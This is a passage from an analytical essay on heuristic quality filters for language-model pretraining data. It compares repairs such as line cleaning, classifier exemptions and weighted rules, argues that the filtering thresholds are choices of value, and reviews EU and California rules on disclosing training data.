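|---|---|---|
| Address and language filters only | 42.4 billion | 41.76 |
| Plus page rules and C4's blocklist | 23.4 billion | 44.24 |
| Plus further page rules and line cleaning | 21.0 billion | 44.68 |
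| Same, without the blocklist and with six more line rules | 27.2 billion | 45.45 |

The last version keeps 16% more text than the second and has the highest score. *FLUX* attributes this to removing bad lines instead of whole pages. But extra line rules can only remove text, so the 6.2 billion tokens regained in the last step must come from dropping the blocklist. They make up 23% of the final total, close to the 21% of tokens that the same blocklist removed from C4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the blocklist deletes a lot of usable text, but weaker evidence that line cleaning itself helps. Chance could also explain part of the small rise from 44.68 to 45.45, since each score comes from a single run.

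The pipeline still deletes many whole pages. It applies Gopher's quality and repetition limits unchanged before any line cleaning, so it deletes the song. After cleaning, it applies a 5% limit like RefinedWeb's, so it would delete the plumber's page even if cleaning removed only its six one-word lines.

### Sparing pages that a classifier rates highly

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) changed the order of the pipeline, scoring pages with a quality classifier before applying any heuristic rules, so they could measure how the rules affect pages with high scores. They used C4's and Gopher's rules, together with a filter that removes text unlike Wikipedia and books.

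| Tokens in 13 crawls | Before the rules | After the rules | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 1,804 billion | 1,380 billion | 23.5% |
| Text the classifier rates highly | 127 billion | 104 billion | 18.1% |

The rules removed highly rated text about three-quarters as often as text in general. Removing 424 billion tokens raised the share of highly rated text in the corpus only from 7.0% to 7.5%. The Dolma paper had reported much the same result when pages were sorted by their resemblance to Wikipedia.

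Su and colleagues therefore proposed applying the rules only to pages with lower ratings. To test this, they trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73% of the tokens coming from Common Crawl. All three versions below use the same text extractor.

| Rules applied to | MMLU | Average of eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 54.1 | 60.9 |
| No pages | 55.5 | 60.3 |
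| Only pages with lower ratings | 57.5 | 60.6 |

Exempting the highly rated pages from the rules raised the score on MMLU's exam questions by 3.4 points over the usual practice, but made no clear difference on the other benchmarks. Removing the rules entirely also did little harm, even though filters usually help most when, as here, there is far more text than the models need. Deduplication and an extractor that drops menus may already have removed much of the text the rules would have caught.

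The classifier in this test was FineWeb-Edu's, which scores pages for educational value, so one would expect a gain on exam questions. It is less likely to spare a song or a forum thread. The choice of classifier matters a great deal. When Su and colleagues compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's rated highly in one crawl, only 10% of the pages on either list were on both. For their final corpus, they combined three classifiers and used each page's best score. This exempts a wider range of pages from the rules, but still not the kinds that none of the three was trained to recognise.

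Vinagre and colleagues tried the same repair on Portuguese pages but dropped it because it kept only 0.4% more pages and took much longer to run. Nvidia's overall gain was also small. The 23 billion tokens it recovered equal 22% of the highly rated text that survives the rules, but only 1.7% of all the surviving text. The repair therefore suits a builder who intends to train heavily on the best-rated pages, but offers little to one who mainly wants more text.

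### Weighing the rules instead of giving each a veto

Under the usual design, one failure is enough to delete a page. Sharma, Padthe and colleagues (2024), in *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models*, combined 14 heuristics into a score. The heuristics include length, word repetition and the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each one gets a weight from an existing language model:

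wᵢ = max(0, (PPL_all − PPLᵢ) ÷ PPL_all)

PPL_all is the model's perplexity on the whole dataset, and PPLᵢ is its perplexity on the text that passes rule i. If PPL_all is 30 and PPLᵢ is 24, the rule's weight is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. A rule gets a weight of zero if the text that passes it is no more predictable than the whole dataset.

A line's score is the total weight of the rules it passes, divided by the total weight of all the rules. If three rules have weights of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, a line that fails only the third scores 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875. A page's score is the average of its lines' scores, with longer lines counting for more, and the builder discards the lowest-scoring share of pages.

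The Meta team trained small models, mostly of 125 to 160 million parameters, for 15 passes over two datasets. Discarding 40% of OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, raised average accuracy on 14 tasks by 0.9 points. Discarding 20% of Wikipedia raised it by 0.8 points. Training on less data also took less time. But the models' perplexity on held-back text from the full datasets rose with every cut, meaning they got worse at predicting the full range of writing in those datasets. People had already selected the text in both datasets, by sharing links or editing articles, so the experiment doesn't show how the score would work on raw web pages. It also doesn't compare the score with using the same 14 rules as vetoes.

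Suppose that failing one of the 21 Gopher limits no longer removed a document, and its score were instead the fraction of limits it passed. The baker's post fails one limit and scores 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95, so it passes any reasonable cut-off. The song fails ten and scores 0.52, because the score counts its only unusual feature, the repeated chorus, ten times. The formula used by Sharma and colleagues has the same weakness, because it calculates each weight separately and ignores overlap between the rules.

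Analysing grammar also takes time. Sharma and colleagues report 26 seconds for 10,000 lines on one processor core. At that speed, and with 30 lines a page, a thousand cores would need about two days to analyse the August 2026 crawl, compared with half an hour for language identification.

### Publishing the measurements

Together AI's RedPajama-V2 includes measurements for each page, so users can choose their own thresholds. For example, someone building a science corpus could accept a page on which only 60% of the words contain letters.

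Keeping the pages that a strict filter would delete, along with their measurements, makes an audit far easier. Outsiders can count what each rule would remove, read samples and test a different limit without processing the raw crawl again. A mistake in one of the measurements would affect everyone who relied on it, but users who have the text can recalculate that measurement.

The drawback is that everyone has to store text they may not want and make choices they may not be equipped to make. A user without time for an audit will probably copy Gopher's thresholds and end up with much the same corpus as the usual filtering would produce. Su and colleagues offer a partial version, a public corpus divided by quality level. But they had already applied the heuristic rules to the medium and low levels, so users can't recover the pages those rules removed.

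### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it recovers | Main cost | New judge of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser limits from labelled samples | At least 10.5 billion pages in CuraWeb | Labelling, and a classifier for the exempt subjects | The labellers, or the model that replaces them |
| Cleaning lines before the page rules | 19% more pages in a Portuguese test | Little computation, but lost short lines | None, the old thresholds remain |
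| Dropping the blocklist and adding line rules | 16% more tokens in FLUX | New line rules to write and check | The people who write the line rules |
| Sparing highly rated pages | 22% more highly rated tokens in Nvidia's test | Scoring every page before the rules | The classifier's training examples |
| Weighted rules | Pages that fail only a few rules | Slow analysis of every line | An existing model's sense of what is predictable |
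| Published measurements | Any page, if the user wants it | Storage, and a decision for every user | Each user |

The recovered amounts can't be used to rank the repairs, because they have different units and starting points. For pages whose text is surrounded by menus, cleaning lines first is the easiest repair to recommend, because it needs no model and leaves the paragraphs intact. It can also remove useful short lines, but a builder can limit this by keeping short lines on pages that look like recipes or transcripts. Cleaning doesn't help a page whose own text breaks a rule, such as a page of worked sums. An exemption or a looser limit is better for such pages, and a builder can use labelled samples to check which of the two brings back less junk.

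A classifier can distinguish a proof full of symbols from an advertisement full of symbols, which no threshold on symbols can do. But its mistakes are harder to trace than a rule's, so builders who let a classifier override the rules have even more reason to keep the rejected pages and their scores.

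## Why are the rules seldom examined as choices of value?

Most of the repairs in the previous section replace a threshold with someone's judgement of good writing, but the threshold was also a judgement. The argument for examining rules about a text's form as value choices has four premises.

1. "Quality" has no meaning apart from a purpose.
2. A rule about form favours some kinds of writing over others.
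3. That preference shapes what a model learns.
4. The people it affects have no say in it.

If quality depends on purpose and the rules favour certain writing, a builder who applies them has made a choice of value, even if that choice has no effect. How much it matters to others depends on what the model learns and who gets a say.

### Does quality depend on a purpose?

Raffel and colleagues deleted source code because their model would never have to write any, but someone training a programming assistant might consider those pages the best in the crawl.

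The trained filters that Lucy and colleagues tested also depend on purpose, because each one scores a page by how closely it resembles a chosen set of good examples. Filters trained on pages linked from Reddit or from Wikipedia's references gave high scores to news sites. Filters trained on Wikipedia's own articles tended to give higher scores to entertainment and science. Even two filters built from Wikipedia differed in which topics they scored highly, with a correlation of only 0.38 between their scores.

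Some text, such as a page of unreadable characters, looks worthless for any purpose. But the disputed cases, such as a recipe's ingredient list, a league table or a song, are readable, and each is useful to some model. Leaving them out is harder to defend for a general-purpose model, because a model meant for every use needs recipes, tables and songs too.

### Does a rule of form favour some kinds of writing?

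Changing a text's form but not its content is one way to test what a rule selects for. C4's terminal punctuation rule deletes all four lines of the forum reply about the sewing machine. If each line ended with a full stop, the rule would keep all four, and the reply would pass C4's three-sentence minimum. The wording would be the same, so the rule must be selecting for punctuation itself.

The filters remove forum posts, even though their builders probably meant only to remove menus and have no opinion about the posts. Removal rates also differ widely between kinds of website, as an earlier section showed.

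However, rules that favour punctuated paragraphs don't necessarily favour educated or wealthy people. Dolma's rules showed no clear preference for pages that resemble Wikipedia, and the Gopher rules showed no clear preference for writers in prestigious occupations.

### Does the preference reach the model?

This premise has the weakest evidence of the four. Deleting a kind of writing matters to a model's users only if the rules remove most of it, other sources don't replace it, and later training doesn't teach the model the same skill. Earlier sections gave some evidence on the first two conditions. But the filtering experiments they described tested models straight after pretraining, so they can't show how much of the loss later training makes up for.

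The closest measurements, also described earlier, come from quality classifiers and not from rules of form.

Writers on the subject tend to assume this premise or hedge it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) describes a hypothetical language filter that deletes non-standard English and predicts, without an experiment, that the resulting model "will perform poorly" on such English. Stranisci and colleagues write that flagging text about Central America *could* lead to geographical bias in what models generate. Lucy and colleagues also call erasure and worse performance potential effects.

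The premise is still plausible, but nobody knows the size of the effect. Deleting nine-tenths of a form of writing probably makes the model somewhat worse at handling it, but deleting a twentieth may do no noticeable harm.

### Do the people affected have a say?

Writers have some say over whether their work is removed from a corpus, but almost none over whether it is kept. A website can use a robots.txt file to opt out of crawling, and some developers honour it. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the makers of the open Swiss model Apertus also applied opt-outs retroactively. They checked which sites had opted out by January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013.

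Writers who want to be included have no equivalent option. A poet who wants her work included whole in training data would first have to learn that the rule exists, and then could only add full stops to her lines.

Users of open corpora can more easily ask about the rules. When bpwl0121 asked FineWeb's team about the terminal punctuation rule, a team member answered with test scores. But the people in that exchange build or study datasets, and forum members and amateur poets are unlikely to join such a discussion.

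Dataset builders could publish the reasons for a rule, or ask a few dozen people who write in a form it affects to read what it deletes. They can fairly object that nobody could consult everyone who wrote the billions of pages. That is a good argument against a vote on every threshold, but it doesn't rule out either of these steps.

### Why builders and critics overlook the rules

Dataset builders call this work cleaning, and the second C in C4 stands for "Clean", which implies that the removed text was dirty. Even critics of filtering treat the rules as cleaning. Before their audit, Stranisci and colleagues applied length rules that included a minimum of five sentences a page, and they cited the C4 paper for the practice. The forum reply about the sewing machine contains no sentence endings, so this rule would probably have removed it before the audit began.

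When researchers do criticise the rules, they often object that the rules are inaccurate. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), which presents a model-based filter for many languages, says a major drawback of heuristic filters is that they cannot assess a document's meaning. But even if a filter could assess meaning perfectly, someone would still have to decide which pages it should keep.

The rules are also simple, which makes them seem neutral. Rae and colleagues chose simple rules for Gopher to remove poor text with as little bias as possible. Soldaini and colleagues followed that reasoning when they left model-based quality filters out of Dolma.

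Simplicity protects a rule against only one source of bias. A word count isn't built from reference texts, so it can't absorb their biases, whereas the classifiers that Lucy's team tested clearly did. But a rule that anyone can check may still exclude some groups far more than others. A police force that accepts nobody under 175 centimetres turns away far more women than men, and the 50-word minimum removes haiku far more often than essays.

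Copying removes another occasion for debate, because nobody on a team that inherits its thresholds has to defend 50 words against 25.

Any remaining discussion of a rule usually ends when the rule raises benchmark scores. A higher score is a legitimate reason to adopt a rule, but when it is treated as sufficient, losses that the benchmarks don't measure are never discussed.

Few dataset builders publish the text their rules delete, which also makes it hard for others to object to the loss. Dodge's team released a version of C4 without the blocklist filter, and Deas and colleagues used it in their own study of the list. The terminal punctuation rule deletes a larger share of text than the blocklist does, but researchers have had fewer such comparisons for studying it.

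Rules of form are also harder to study for bias than blocklists. Researchers can audit a blocklist by searching the removed pages for words such as "transgender" or "Muslim", but there is no such word to search for when a page lost lines because they lacked full stops. To check whether a rule of form affects some groups of writers more than others, researchers first have to find out who wrote each page, as Lucy and colleagues did.

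Commercial secrecy is the remaining reason the rules are seldom examined as choices of value. Lucy's team wanted to study how filters work in combination, but noted that well-known commercial models often lack documentation detailed enough for this.

### The case for the rules

A value judgement can be a good one, and several facts count in the rules' favour.

The most important reason is that anyone can work out by hand what the rules remove, while testing is the only way to find out which pages a classifier favours. Lucy and colleagues reproduced the quality classifier used for GPT-3 and removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. This removed a third of the pages from home inspectors and about a quarter of those from estate agents. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the classifier's weights, and it would be hard to say which weights to change.

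Most of the removed text may also be junk. The figures in *CuraWeb* are consistent with this, since its model might reject up to 60% of what the usual rules remove. On a crawl full of spam, a builder might consider it acceptable to lose one poem for every hundred menus removed. That position is defensible, but it would be easier to assess if builders stated how much good text they were willing to lose.

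The measured differences between regions are modest, at most about five percentage points for the Gopher rules. They are too small to show that these rules exclude whole parts of the English-speaking world.

Lucy's team also points out that creators may object to the use of their work because of copyright or because nobody asked them. Removal is a good outcome for these writers, but the rules produce it only by accident. They delete an unpunctuated post whose writer would have been happy to contribute and keep a well-punctuated essay whose writer would have refused. Honouring opt-outs serves both writers better than any test of punctuation.

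### Who has examined filtering as a choice of value?

Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) analysed how creators of computer vision datasets described their datasets, and found that they tended to value efficiency over care, universality over context, and impartiality over openness about their own standpoint. Much of this fits heuristic filters too. The rules are fast, builders apply the same thresholds to every kind of page, and Gopher's team offered the rules as a way to limit bias.

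Gururangan and colleagues (2022) brought the question to language models by examining the language ideology in data selection, meaning the beliefs about whose language is good that are built into a selection method. They ran GPT-3's quality filter, a classifier, on articles from American high school newspapers. As Lucy and colleagues summarise the result, text from wealthier, more educated and urban areas was more likely to count as high quality. Lucy and colleagues' study also found that classifiers and the Gopher rules favour different text, so the result can't be assumed to hold for rules about form.

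Lucy and colleagues tested such rules and call decisions about what to keep "underscrutinized". Most later audits have gone back to studying blocklists and trained filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a broad review, states that quality filters often exclude both communities and topics. It relies on Lucy's and Gururangan's studies for this claim, so it draws attention to the problem but adds no new measurements.

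Dataset builders have done some of this work themselves. The FineWeb paper analyzes bias in how words for social groups appear in the finished corpus, which contains only the text the filters kept. If a religion appears mostly alongside certain words, the cause could be the web itself or the filters. A team that still has the raw text could distinguish the two with little extra work by running the same count on the text before filtering.

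Datasheets, the structured descriptions published with datasets, go a little further. FineWeb's datasheet includes a warning that code is scarce in the dataset. This helps people who already know they need code, but the warning doesn't include the builders' reasons for accepting the loss.

The questionnaire from Stranisci and colleagues may be the most useful model for judging rules of form. They asked two annotators whether they would remove a text, what harm keeping it could cause, and what harm removing it could cause. Most labelling schemes for quality leave out the last question. The annotators agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their agreement score implies that they would have matched on about 72% by chance, because both wanted to keep most of the texts. A dataset builder who reuses the questions should recruit more than two annotators.

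### Do disclosure laws cover filtering?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

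That form doesn't require developers to name any rule that filters text by features such as punctuation. The compulsory questions in its section on processing concern copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Developers have to describe in general terms the blacklists, keywords and classifiers they use against illegal material, but the instructions say these measures "do not include data selection practices". The summary therefore has to mention a list of terms used to find terrorist propaganda, but not a rule that deletes unpunctuated lines. Developers also report the size of their data only after processing, and only in broad ranges, so outsiders can't calculate what share was removed.

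One question comes closer, because developers who used only part of a large public dataset must describe their general approach to selecting that part. A strict official could apply this to a company that filters Common Crawl, but the answer "We selected high-quality English text" would probably be enough.

The European Commission left out the details to keep confidential exactly how companies curate their data. Yet the same notice expects the summaries to help other companies assess how diverse the data is and protect cultural and linguistic diversity. A list of websites won't help much with that if filters removed most of the lines from the poems on those sites.

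The voluntary transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does mention cleaning. So does a California law that took effect in January 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024).

| Requirement | What it covers about filtering | Who can read the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Measures against illegal content | Everyone |
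| EU code of practice | A general description of cleaning, about 300 words | Authorities on request, and companies that build on the model |
| EU code of practice | Reasons for the main choices in training, about 200 words | Authorities on request |
| California AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and for what purpose | Everyone |

California's law comes closest to requiring a justification, because developers must publish the purpose of their cleaning. But they need only give a "high-level summary", and a sentence about improving quality might be enough. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's first disclosure as a short summary that touches on each of the law's 12 categories. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions and withheld details of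 particular datasets.

Compliance in Europe started slowly. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries and one similar document, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By August, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had published some. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most summaries about a C for transparency. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists more, with 80 summaries found and 46 models without one.

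Some of the gaps the AI Accountability Lab found also make filters harder to audit. Most developers name Common Crawl as a source but don't say which crawls they used, so nobody can fetch the same raw pages and compare them with what a rule would keep. Microsoft writes that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether it did.

Even a careful summary can leave out the rules. Blankvoort and colleagues gave their highest marks to the summary for the first version of Apertus. The Swiss National AI Institute's summary for version 1.5 mentions "quality filtering" and names its training datasets, which include FineWeb2 and an educational selection from *DataComp-LM*. Both derive from corpora filtered with Gopher's rules. The summary doesn't mention a 50-word minimum, so readers would have to know those corpora or follow the links to the code to learn of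 it. Apertus's developers at least publish that code, unlike most commercial developers.

### A justification for the terminal punctuation rule

No law requires builders to justify any of their rules, but they could justify one in a paragraph, as a hypothetical builder does in the statement below. The test results and the figure for free verse come from studies described in earlier sections, but the details about reading deleted lines and the supply of text are invented.

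> We delete every line that doesn't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. We are building a model to answer questions in standard English, and most of the unpunctuated lines are menus, buttons and product details. In our test crawl the rule removed 30% of the tokens and raised the score on HellaSwag. We read 400 deleted lines and would have liked to keep 90, mostly from forums, poems and recipes. The rule also deletes nearly nine in ten lines of published free verse. We add poetry from books, but nothing we have replaces small forums or amateur verse, so we expect the model to be worse at both, though we have not measured how much worse. A milder rule that deletes whole pages with few punctuated lines removed a third as much text and scored about the same, but it leaves menus on the pages it keeps. We chose the stricter rule because we have ten times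 as much text as we can train on, and we will test it again if that changes. A sample of the deleted lines is public, and readers can report mistakes to the address below.

The statement gives a purpose, so a team with a different purpose can see that the rule may not suit it. It also records the writing the builder gave up and the condition under which the decision should change. Critics can use these details to challenge the decision. A reader could argue that the milder rule is better because it removes less text for about the same score, or that 90 good lines in 400 is too many to lose.

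A statement of about 200 words would take up two-thirds of the space that the EU's code recommends for all data processing. Statements of this length for all 14 steps in C4's code would need about 2,800 words, which is too long for an official form but would fit easily in the appendix of a technical paper.

A team like FineWeb's would already have results from testing the rule. It would still have to read the deleted lines and measure how well the model predicts forum threads and amateur poems. One person could read 400 lines in an afternoon, and the measurement needs no new training runs if the team has kept the models from those tests.
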